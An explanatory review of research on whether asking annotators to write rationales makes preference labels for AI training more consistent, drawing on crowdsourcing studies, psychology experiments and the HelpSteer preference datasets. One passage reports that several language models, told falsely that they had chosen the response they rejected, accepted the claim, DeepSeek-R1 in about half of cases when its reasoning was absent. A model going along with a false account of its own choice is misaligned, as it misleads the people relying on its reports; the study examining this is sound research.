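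The 84% figure depends on keeping only workers who justified their training answers in complex prose, and the budget excludes the cost of training and screening. Without this filter, MicroTalk did only about as well as extra votes at a budget of 30 cents per sentence. Chen and colleagues tried a similar filter, but it didn't improve the quality of their workers.

### Arguing back

Cicero, unlike MicroTalk, let workers reply to the arguments they read. Workers first passed a quiz on the rules and practised choosing the best of several arguments. They then judged a batch of sentences alone and wrote a reason for each answer. The software paired workers who disagreed about a sentence, showed them each other's reasons and opened a live chat, which either person could end. It could then match each of them with someone else who disagreed with them.

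Discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in a comparison group of 12 workers who followed MicroTalk's procedure. The difference was statistically significant.

Another 12 workers tried a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. They had to find the word related to at least one "positive" clue but to none of the "negative" ones. Suppose the positive clues are "suit" and "tie" and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". "Card" is a better answer than "business", which is too close to "corporation", or "knot", which is a unit of speed. The real puzzles had seven to ten candidate words.

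Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% afterwards. With 12 workers and seven puzzles, that corresponds to an increase from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without discussion, and workers earned a bonus for holding the correct answer when a discussion ended. The researchers had also checked that each puzzle had one best answer, but few preference comparisons have one.

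Cicero can keep pairing workers who disagree until it runs out of new pairs, so high agreement at the end would be unsurprising even if workers just wore each other down. The rise in accuracy suggests that they mostly didn't. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and sorted workers' reasons for changing their answers about the sentences. They attributed 79% of the changes to being convinced by an argument, 18% to learning the rules and 3% to agreeing on what the question meant. No category covers workers who gave in to end the chat, which a transcript might not reveal.

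### Which disagreements discussion settles

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested whether people need to hear reasons or only to learn how others voted. Workers judged sentences like those in MicroTalk, or decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. They first judged each item alone and highlighted evidence, then joined three-person text chats in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of discussion, each person privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

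Two small control groups reconsidered their answers without chat. One group of 26 people first saw how others had voted, and the other, of 24, got no new information. On the sentences with gold labels, neither group improved detectably, while workers who talked became significantly more accurate. This is the best evidence here that discussion corrects errors and people aren't just following the vote. However, the scoring left out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable". If workers used that option for cases they would otherwise have got wrong, this would make discussion look better than it was.

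The researchers' direct test for conformity is less convincing. In 136 cases where the group initially split two to one, the whole group ended up agreeing with the initial majority about half the time. The researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that adopted the minority view. If few of them adopted the minority view, the majority view prevailed in nearly every group that reached agreement. The dissenter also had a financial reason to give in or to persuade the others, because the researchers offered a bonus only if everyone in the group chose the correct answer.

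Workers disagreed more about sarcasm than about where people had lived, but once the researchers controlled for other factors, discussion was no less likely to settle disagreements about sarcasm. Workers had no official definition of sarcasm to appeal to, so discussion can produce agreement even when nothing establishes who is right.

Groups were less likely to agree when their members blamed the dispute on subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Members named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to settle it. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were also less likely to agree, and when they did agree, they were less likely to be right. This may be because in the most successful discussions, one well-informed person explained a rule to the others.

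### Explanations written by a language model

A requester can also have a language model write the reasons. Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, asked eleven volunteers to decide whether 200 Instagram captions were sponsored. Seven saw only the captions, and eight also saw key phrases and a short explanation from ChatGPT. Four of the volunteers did both. The explanations left out ChatGPT's verdict, but annotators could often guess it.

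Krippendorff's alpha was 15.65% higher with the explanations. This is a relative increase, so an alpha of 0.50, for example, would become about 0.58. The share of captions on which everyone agreed rose by 8 percentage points.

At least some of this agreement seems to come from annotators following ChatGPT. Their majority label matched ChatGPT's on 85.5% of captions when they saw no explanations and 90.5% when they did. Among the four people who labelled captions both with and without explanations, the match rose from 78.5% to 87%, although they called almost the same share of captions sponsored each time. This suggests that they changed some labels to "sponsored" and others away from it to match the model. The researchers had also instructed ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" in uncertain cases, and annotators called 59.8% of captions sponsored with its explanations, compared with 54.6% without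 them.

The only clear check on accuracy came from captions with an explicit disclosure, such as "#ad". Annotators identified 90.6% of these without explanations and 93.75% with them, a difference of one caption in 32. ChatGPT's explanations may have improved the labels on the other captions, but the experiment can't show this. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that annotators who agree may be consistently making the wrong judgment.

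All eight annotators read explanations from the same model, much as all of Tom's reviewers saw the same rating, so any bias in the model reaches all of them. Using a language model to play several participants in a discussion could create a similar problem. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which several models labeled utterances while playing different experts. Labels were more alike when one model played different experts than when different models played the same expert. The paper doesn't claim to have established why, but characters played by one model may agree mainly because they share that model.

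### Telling correction from conformity without gold labels

One way to detect conformity without gold labels is to have several separate groups discuss the same item. Suppose 60% of people initially call a review sarcastic, and every group of three adopts its initial majority view. Everyone within a group will then agree, but only 65% of groups will choose "sarcastic", so two groups will agree 54% of the time, barely more than the 52% for two people who haven't discussed the review. If discussion instead uncovers something that settles the question, separate groups should reach the same verdict. Schaekermann and colleagues' public dataset could support this test, since up to 16 groups discussed each of the most ambiguous cases.

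A requester could also show some annotators only the other person's label and others the label with its reason. If both groups switch equally often, the reason probably has little effect on whether people switch. Asking annotators to judge the item again some weeks later would help identify those who had only given in, because they should be more likely to return to their first answer. It wouldn't identify those sincerely convinced by a bad argument.

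Testing people on new items can show whether they learned anything that lasts. Chen and colleagues gave workers four further sentences to judge alone. Accuracy was 66.7% for workers who hadn't argued, 69.3% for those who had read counter-arguments and 73.9% for those who had discussed their answers, but the differences weren't statistically significant. An equivalent test for preferences would check whether people who have talked agree more often on new pairs. If they do, they probably now share a standard, though it may not be a good one.

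Annotators sometimes change their preference because they discover a mistake. For example, an annotator who chose the shorter of two egg recipes may switch after learning from someone else's reason that its six minutes of cooking leaves a large egg from the fridge runny. But if they switch because the other person finds short answers rude, the dataset loses one person's preference and counts the other's twice. The requester can keep the original preference by storing the label each person gave before reading anyone else's reason.

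## Psychology experiments on giving reasons for one's preferences

Annotators can also change their preferences just by trying to explain them. Psychologists have tested this mostly on students judging things like jams, posters and apartments. In several experiments, people who thought about their reasons ended up with preferences that were less stable or further from expert opinion. In others, giving reasons made people less susceptible to irrelevant influences. The results may conflict partly because the experiments differed in what people judged and when they had to give their reasons.

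### Reasons that change the preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students for their preferences among brands of strawberry jam and compared these with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. Among popular accounts of the study, Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* gives a correlation with the experts of 0.55 for students who only rated the jams, and Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam* gives 0.11 for students who explained their preferences.

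In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, whereas evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike. The second exercise resembles an annotation form on which annotators score each of ten qualities before giving an overall verdict.

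Agreement with experts is a questionable test of a preference, since someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and let people judge their own choices instead. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones, such as a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". They randomly assigned about half of the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university and their main subject, so both groups had to explain something. All the women then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one of their choice to take home.

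Women who gave reasons for liking or disliking the posters rated the art posters about 1 point lower on a nine-point scale than the other women did, and the humorous ones about 1.6 points higher. Of the women who gave reasons, 14 of 22 (64%) took an art poster, compared with 20 of 21 (95%) in the comparison group. With so few women, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

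An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. Women who had given reasons were roughly 0.7 standard deviations less satisfied than those who had not.

### Why explaining might shift a preference

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people often form a good overall impression without knowing how they weighed its parts. When they look for reasons, they find the ones that are easy to put into words and sound plausible. If those reasons point towards a different preference, people adopt it, at least for a while. Later, when they stop thinking about the reasons, they return to their usual way of judging and regret the choice.

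The reasons the women wrote fit the first part of this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although the comparison group didn't much like these posters. For the art posters, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20. It seems to be easier to say what is good about a humorous poster than about an art poster.

The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons correlated at 0.93 with her ratings of the posters. That correlation alone doesn't show that the reasons caused the ratings, because someone who already likes a poster will write nice things about it. The difference in ratings between the two randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence.

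The evidence for the second part, that people regret the choice once their old preference returns, is weaker. On this account, women who gave reasons but still took an art poster had no special cause for regret. Yet they averaged −0.10 on satisfaction, compared with 0.23 for women in the comparison group who took an art poster, on a scale where the overall average is 0. This gap is nearly as large as the one between the full groups. It could be a fluke, since the women had sorted themselves by choosing a poster and only 33 who took art posters answered the phone questions. Still, it means the drop in satisfaction didn't clearly come from switching posters.

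Giving reasons may change people's preferences less when they know the subject well. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters 5.6 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who didn't. Among women who had taken more art courses, the averages were 6.5 with reasons and 6.3 without. The difference in effect between the two groups was not statistically significant at the conventional level in these ratings, but Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on political attitudes with the same pattern. They suggest that knowledgeable people's beliefs about a subject mostly agree with each other, so whichever ones come to mind will support the original preference.

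The effect of giving reasons also depends on what is being judged. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones, so explaining the preference shouldn't change it. Even a false reason does no harm if it supports what the person already felt.

### Whether the preference becomes less steady

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) note in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* that a bad way of judging can still be consistent. Giving reasons lowers self-consistency only if it makes people weigh things differently from one occasion to the next.

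*Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments* (Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, 1996) found evidence that thinking about reasons makes people weight features less consistently. Participants rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that differed in six features, such as whether the nose was straight or crooked. Half of them had to think about their reasons before each rating. The researchers used regression to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and the weighting was less consistent among those who had thought about reasons. A second study with 60 photographs from a college yearbook supported the same conclusion.

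A simple model shows why shifting weights could matter more for complicated items. Suppose a rating is a weighted sum of k features, and each weight varies at random between occasions with standard deviation s. If every feature is equally prominent, the difference between two ratings of the same item has a standard deviation of s√(2k). Ratings of an item with nine features are then about 1.7 times as inconsistent as ratings of an item with three.

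Nordgren and Dijksterhuis measured self-consistency directly by having students rate the same items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. They told some students to think hard and come up with clear reasons before each rating, and others to go with their first impression. Students gave each rating by marking an unnumbered line, which the researchers scored on a 50-point scale. Extra items that appeared only once helped disguise the repeats. The table shows the average change between the two ratings, so higher numbers mean less consistency.

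| Items rated | Students | Thinking of reasons | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine attributes | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three attributes | 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

The jellybean experiment also had a group with no instructions about how to think, whose average change was 3.44. This suggests that looking for reasons made people less consistent, and not that first impressions made them unusually steady. (The 60 students were divided among all three groups, and the 90 in the apartment experiment rated both types of apartment.)

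The apartment results fit the model loosely. Among students who thought of reasons, those given nine attributes were 1.45 times as inconsistent as those given three, while among the other students the ratio was only 1.05. In a fifth experiment, all 93 students deliberated about Chinese characters, but the researchers varied how many qualities they had to consider. The average change was 5.61 for students who judged by symmetry alone, 6.83 for those who found their own reasons and 7.25 for those who considered five listed qualities.

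The painting experiment gives no sign that students who went with first impressions seemed consistent because they marked everything near the middle of the line. Half of the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. These students rated the New York paintings 3.3 points higher than the Boston ones, compared with 1.6 points higher for students who thought of reasons, though the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly for either set.

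Participants gave ratings rather than choosing between two responses, but the same kind of noise could reverse a choice. In the first experiment, thinking about reasons increased the average change in ratings by about a third. If the noise in an annotator's choices grew by a third and followed a normal distribution, an annotator who had repeated their choice on a given pair 73% of the time would repeat it about 65% of the time.

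The published results probably overstate the effect. The p-values for the main comparisons in all five experiments were between about 0.03 and 0.05, just under the usual significance threshold. If the true effects were exactly as large as reported, experiments of this size would fail to reach significance almost half the time, and all five would succeed only about one time in twenty. A related claim from Dijksterhuis's group, that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after conscious thought, failed to replicate in a much larger 2015 study by Nieuwenstein and colleagues.

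The students also did far less than an annotator who writes a rationale. They wrote nothing down, and in the first session with Chinese characters, those who looked for reasons took an average of 4.6 seconds per character, compared with 2.4 for the others. Two extra seconds may be enough time to disturb a first impression but not to replace it with a considered judgment.

People can also become more consistent through practice alone. In *Featural processing in face preferences* (Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine, 2003), students rated the same 32 cartoon faces six times. Over the six rounds, each student's most important feature gained influence relative to the remaining variation in their ratings, while less important features and combinations of features didn't. A second experiment with realistic faces showed a similar pattern that narrowly missed the researchers' stricter threshold for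 significance. Nobody had to give reasons in either experiment. If a company adds a rationale box halfway through a project and self-consistency then rises, the rise may therefore be due to practice.

### Framing and irrelevant options

Reasons look more useful when something irrelevant is influencing the choice. Framing effects occur when the wording of the same options changes which one people choose. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told instead that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble.

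Miller and Fagley reported in 1991 that the framing effect disappeared when people had to give a rationale for their choice. In 1997, Sieck and Yates found that writing about the problem before choosing reduced framing effects and made people more confident. The added confidence is not always a benefit, because people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In 2003, LeBoeuf and Shafir reported the less encouraging finding that framing effects persisted when people gave problems more thought. People who enjoy thinking hard were as easily swayed as others by the first version they saw, but they were more likely to stick to their earlier choice when they later saw the second version. This made them more consistent, but partly with a choice influenced by the wording they happened to see first. A preference dataset could have the same problem if careful annotators repeated a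 choice that had depended on which response appeared first.

*Aligning to Illusions* cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted the preferences annotators gave for RLHF. Requiring rationales might reduce this effect if it made annotators look past the presentation, but the framing experiments had conflicting results on whether it would.

Having to justify a choice can also increase the influence of an irrelevant option. Suppose an annotator can't decide between the short egg recipe, A, and the longer one, B. The requester adds a third response, C, which is a copy of B that omits the remark about large eggs and has two spelling mistakes. C adds no information about A or B, but the annotator can now easily justify choosing B by saying that it is clearly better than C. Psychologists call the increased preference for B the attraction effect.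 Simonson found in 1989 that it tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

A comparison of only two responses can't include a decoy. But some annotation tasks show several responses at once, as in Gooding and colleagues' old interface, where annotators picked the best of five summaries. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so a decoy could easily appear by chance. If so, written reasons might increase agreement on B because of the decoy rather than B's merits compared with A's.

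### Who will read the reasons

In the poster experiment, the researchers told the women they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter later dropped the pages in the bin. An annotator's reasons usually go to someone who may check them and may decide whether the annotator gets more work. Research on accountability, the expectation that one will have to explain oneself to others, is therefore a better guide to the effects of writing reasons that others may check.

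Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability leads to more careful thought only under fairly specific conditions. People have to know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they mustn't know what the audience already thinks. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reach their judgments than with the judgments themselves. People who know what the audience wants tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend their choice.

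Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared two forms of accountability in 1996. People who expected to explain how they made their judgments generally judged better than people who expected to answer only for how the judgments turned out. One plausible explanation is that people who worry about the result feel more pressure but don't learn how to do better.

A requester can easily create the less useful form. If annotators earn a bonus for matching the majority, or lose work for disagreeing with a reviewer, they have a reason to guess what others will choose and then write a rationale for it. Agreement would rise and the rationales would look better, because everyone would be arguing for the expected answer. Annotators have less reason to guess if the reviewer assesses whether the rationale addresses both responses, whichever one they picked.

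### Whether the stated reason caused the choice

A rationale can help a requester understand a label only if it is related to why the annotator chose that label. People often can't tell why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a well-known experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and people instead cited differences that didn't exist.

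In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked people to explain why they had picked the face now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. They gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they hadn't made, which the researchers called choice blindness. Later experiments found it in other areas, although people noticed reversals of their moral attitudes more often, between a third and a half of the time.

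The swapping experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* applied this method to AI responses. Each annotator made 20 comparisons, and half of these were followed by a new page with a single response, described as the one the annotator had selected, and a request to justify the choice. Some of these pages showed the rejected response instead. Annotators pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

Given two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" about the object's brightness.

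People who didn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Nine people described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had pointed out none at the time. They may have assumed they had clicked on the wrong response or that the website had a fault. The page didn't show the other response for comparison, and any response of reasonable quality has something to praise.

Many of the original choices may also have been close to toss-ups. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Losing track of a choice one barely cared about is less worrying than losing track of a firm one. The experiment didn't measure how strongly people preferred each response, so it can't separate weak preferences from firm ones.

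Justifications for undetected swaps looked the same as genuine ones in length and in how long people took to write them. A requester who discarded short or hasty rationales would therefore have kept most of the justifications for choices the annotators hadn't made. This weakens the idea that a good rationale shows its label is reliable. The 91% of swaps that drew no objection doesn't measure the error rate of preference labels, because ordinary annotation tools don't swap the responses and the annotators in this experiment chose before seeing the false page.

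Choice blindness can also change later preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* cites experiments in which false feedback about which face people had chosen influenced their later choices, and in which reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Writing a rationale might have a similar effect without any deception. An annotator who picks B almost at random and then writes that it is "clearer" may pick B again next week because they remember defending it. The annotator would be more self-consistent, but the requester would have helped create the preference it was trying to measure.

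The same study tested whether written reasons help language models keep track of their choices. Each of fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of responses and was then calmly told that it had chosen the one it rejected. With the original reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When the first answer contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly for four models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always caught the error with or without the reasoning.

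For some models, then, a reason recorded at the time of the choice works as a reminder. It might do the same for people, but the human experiment didn't test this because annotators wrote their reasons only after the swap. In a fairer test, people would write a reason right after choosing and see the false choice later, with or without their written reason beside it.

### Which conditions an annotation task resembles

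Annotators sometimes compare AI responses on how well they do the job and sometimes on taste. If one response contains a serious mistake or ignores half of the question, the easiest reason to state is usually the one that should decide the label. Stating it should then make the label more consistent, particularly if the annotator knows the subject well enough to recognise the mistake. If both responses are sound and differ mainly in warmth or rhythm, the annotator's task is closer to that of the women choosing posters, and stating a reason may not help.

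Many comparisons combine both problems, and annotators often judge subjects they know little about. Responses also differ in many ways at once, and Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found that giving reasons made people less consistent under that condition. A requester could ask annotators to consider only one or two criteria. In the fifth experiment, the students who judged only symmetry were the most consistent, but partly because they had an easier question to answer. If annotators judge only factual accuracy, their labels will provide little evidence of which response people would rather have.

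The jam, poster and face experiments are harder to compare with annotation because people in them thought about reasons before giving their ratings, whereas annotation tools often ask for a rationale after the choice. The first few labels from such a tool should be fairly safe from the effects in those experiments. By the hundredth pair, though, annotators know they will be asked for a rationale and may already be looking for a response they can defend. Comparing early labels with later ones wouldn't isolate this effect, because annotators also get more practice. A requester would need a second group that does the same work without writing rationales.

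The requester should also wait before showing annotators the same pair again to see whether giving reasons has made their preferences more stable. In the poster experiment, the women who gave reasons were at first as happy with their posters as the comparison group, and a difference appeared only when the researchers phoned weeks later. An annotator who sees the same pair an hour later may still have the same reasons in mind. A repeat after several weeks, with no rationale box, would be a better test of whether the preference lasts.

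## Agreement in preference datasets that include written rationales

At least two large preference datasets include a written rationale with every label. Paid annotators compared thousands of pairs of AI responses, so these datasets are closer to everyday annotation than the jam and poster experiments. They show how often people agree when they have to give reasons, and the rationales may help explain why people disagree. But they can't show whether writing rationales affected agreement, because no comparison group labelled the same pairs without writing them. High agreement could be due to well-trained annotators or easy pairs, and low agreement might have been even lower without the rationales.

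Comparing long rationales with short ones in the same dataset doesn't solve this problem. Careful annotators may write more, and everyone may write more about difficult pairs. Either habit would link length with agreement even if writing didn't affect anyone's choice.

### Raw agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) released what they believed was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with rationales written by people. They hired annotators through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses. They first rated each response on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, then compared the two on a six-point scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). They also explained their preference in free text, averaging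 about four sentences.

The researchers left zero, which would have meant a tie, off the scale to make annotators look harder at small differences. Annotators could still mark both responses as invalid.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two labels. A disagreement between −3 and 3, which are six points apart, therefore counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1, which are two points apart, although the annotators chose different winners in both cases.

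The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489 even though every annotator had to write a rationale, so requiring rationales doesn't guarantee high agreement.

### How filtering raised the figure

Wang and colleagues then filtered the labels by keeping the three closest together for each pair of responses and dropping the pair if those three spanned more than two points. In their example, four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. If the second annotator had answered 1 instead of −1, the three closest labels would have been 1, 2 and 3. The pair would have stayed in the dataset with an overall preference of 2, and the −3 would have been discarded.

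This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. The researchers then dropped 22% of the remaining pairs, those whose three labels averaged roughly zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. About 70% of the original pairs remained after both steps.

On every pair left after filtering, the labels the researchers kept all favour the same response. Because the scale has no zero, three labels within two points of each other can disagree about the winner only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s. Such a mix averages either −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the second step removes the pair. The disagreement remaining in the final 0.878 is therefore only about how much better the winner is. In the unfiltered data, even the three closest labels disagreed about the winner on about 30% of pairs.

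Random labels would also look reliable after this treatment. Suppose three annotators choose among the six answers by rolling a die. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 span no more than two points. In 54 of these all three annotators favour the same response, and the other six are mixes of −1 and 1. When annotators use the scale in the same way overall, quadratic-weighted kappa is:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators) / (2 × variance of the labels)

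Among the 60 surviving combinations, the average squared gap is 1.47 and the variance is 4.3, so kappa is 1 − 1.47 / 8.6, or 0.83. Dropping the six mixed combinations raises it to 0.86. (If the calculation treats −1 and 1 as neighbouring answers, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77.)

The annotators did much better than random labeling, which would have lost 72% of pairs at the first step. The evidence for this is the raw kappa and the number of pairs lost, not the kappa after filtering, because the filter can produce a kappa above 0.8 from almost any set of labels.

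Even the number of pairs lost depends on how many people judged each pair. When five annotators judge a pair, at least three always favour the same response, and three labels on the same side of the scale never span more than two points, so the pair always passes the first step. For example, if the labels were −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the dataset would record response 2 as "better", although two of the five annotators thought response 1 was much better.

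### Higher agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six-point scale, again with three to five annotators per pair. The dataset has 40,476 pairs in four groups: general, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, software experience for code, and fluency for the other languages.

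The preference rationales were shorter this time, at one or two sentences each. Under the guidelines, annotators were to start by stating which response was better, and to avoid vague claims and first-person statements such as "I think that". They also wrote a separate explanation of 50 to 250 words for each response's helpfulness score, without mentioning the other response.

The overall kappa was 0.890, with values from 0.857 for the multilingual pairs to 0.897 for code. These figures were calculated after the labels were filtered. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, and don't credit the rationales.

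Their paper lists 0.878 for the earlier dataset beside 0.890 for the new one, but the two figures come from different stages of filtering. The new figure includes pairs that average zero, so the earlier dataset's 0.843 is a fairer comparison.

Much of that remaining difference may come from how annotators used the scale. The overall preferences had a standard deviation of 1.95 in the new dataset and 1.72 in the old one, because annotators gave stronger verdicts. Stronger verdicts increase the gaps expected between annotators by chance, which raises kappa even if annotators agree no more closely. If the average squared gap between annotators had stayed the same, the wider spread would have raised kappa from 0.843 to about 0.88. The multilingual pairs, which came from a different vendor, had the narrowest spread and the lowest kappa. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained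 its annotators to give stronger judgments.

Filtered agreement rose even though the rationales became much shorter, from an average of 483 characters in the old dataset to 215 in the new one. Longer rationales therefore don't explain the increase. The comparison doesn't show that short rationales work better, because the annotators, prompts and responses also changed.

The guidelines may also have raised agreement independently of the rationales, because the rules left annotators little to decide after scoring both responses. Annotators for the new dataset had to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and choose the shorter response if the two were tied on everything. They could call a response "much better" only if its helpfulness score was at least two points higher.

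### Comparisons with other datasets

Agreement figures for other labels use the same kappa, but the tasks and scales are different.

| Labels | What annotators did | Kappa before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compared two responses on six points, with no ties | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness | Rated one response on five points | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 rating differences | Rated two responses separately; researchers subtracted the ratings | 0.389 |
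| MultiPref | Compared two responses on five points, including a tie | 0.268 |

The helpfulness ratings from *HelpSteer2* (2024) cover the same responses and come from the same annotation project, but they are an imperfect comparison because rating one response is a different task from choosing between two. The annotators also gave these ratings just before writing a rationale for their preference, so expecting to explain themselves could have affected the ratings as well. Filtering and further review raised the kappa for these ratings too, from 0.465 to 0.706.

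*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated the other two figures. It converted HelpSteer2 ratings into preferences by subtracting one response's rating from the other's. The difference contains the noise in both ratings, so it would probably be less reliable than a direct comparison even if nobody wrote a rationale.

MultiPref is closer in form to HelpSteer2-Preference, since its annotators chose between two responses. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any written rationales for it. However, its annotators could record a tie, and they came from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. MultiPref also has many more disagreements about when a chatbot should refuse a request. Any of these differences could explain why agreement is lower than in HelpSteer2-Preference.

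### How annotators read before they choose

Requiring rationales could raise agreement by making annotators read more closely. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured how people read while they compared responses. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Participants moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words, so the researchers could record which words each person uncovered and for how long. After choosing a response, participants ticked a reason: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

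Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. Participants re-read part of the text in 54% of comparisons, most often in the response they ended up choosing. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed (p = 0.001). Looping, or going back and forth between the two responses, was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). Perhaps people re-read to check a choice they have nearly made, and loop when they can't decide.

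A difficult pair could cause both looping and disagreement, so these associations don't show that reading habits affected the labels. The tests also treat the comparisons as independent, although each person made ten of them and each pair had three annotators, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

Annotators who agreed read about as much of the text as those who disagreed, uncovering 58% of the words compared with 57%. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Difficult pairs could also explain the slower reading, but nothing in these results suggests that more reading alone would increase agreement.

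Participants often skipped the end of a response, especially the one they rejected. If having to write a rationale made them finish both responses, they might catch a mistake near the end. But someone who stopped halfway could still write a sensible reason based on the first half, and a requester reading it might not notice that they hadn't finished.

The association between the tick-box reasons and agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). De Langis and colleagues present this as a test of whether annotators who give the same reason agree more often, but a simple test of that would have one degree of freedom, and theirs has four. Four fits a comparison of agreement rates across the five reasons, so the result may instead mean that people who tick "more accurate", for example, agree more often than people who tick "other". The p-value also matches the test statistic before any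 correction for multiple tests, so the corrected result would be further from significance.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers used 100 of these pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.6.

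| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement on a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error.

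Their method can't fully support that conclusion. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and responses, and don't mention using rationales from the annotators. The last row of the table refers to mistakes by the AI, and no row covers an annotator who misread a response or clicked at random. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a plausible cause for a disagreement that was an accident. Some disagreement probably also comes from annotators who would choose differently if they saw the same pair again.

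Written rationales could help separate mistakes from differences in taste. Suppose two annotators disagree about the egg recipes. If one writes that A gives no cooking time, that annotator has misread A, which gives a time of six minutes. If one prefers A because it is short and the other prefers B because it covers large eggs, both have read the recipes correctly but value different things.

The published rationales are less useful for studying agreement than they could be. Wang and colleagues analysed 24,698 rationales for HelpSteer2-Preference, with at most three per pair, and the number of pairs matches the dataset after the first filter. Their analysis therefore seems to leave out the pairs with the widest disagreements and, for many other pairs, the reasons given by outvoted annotators.

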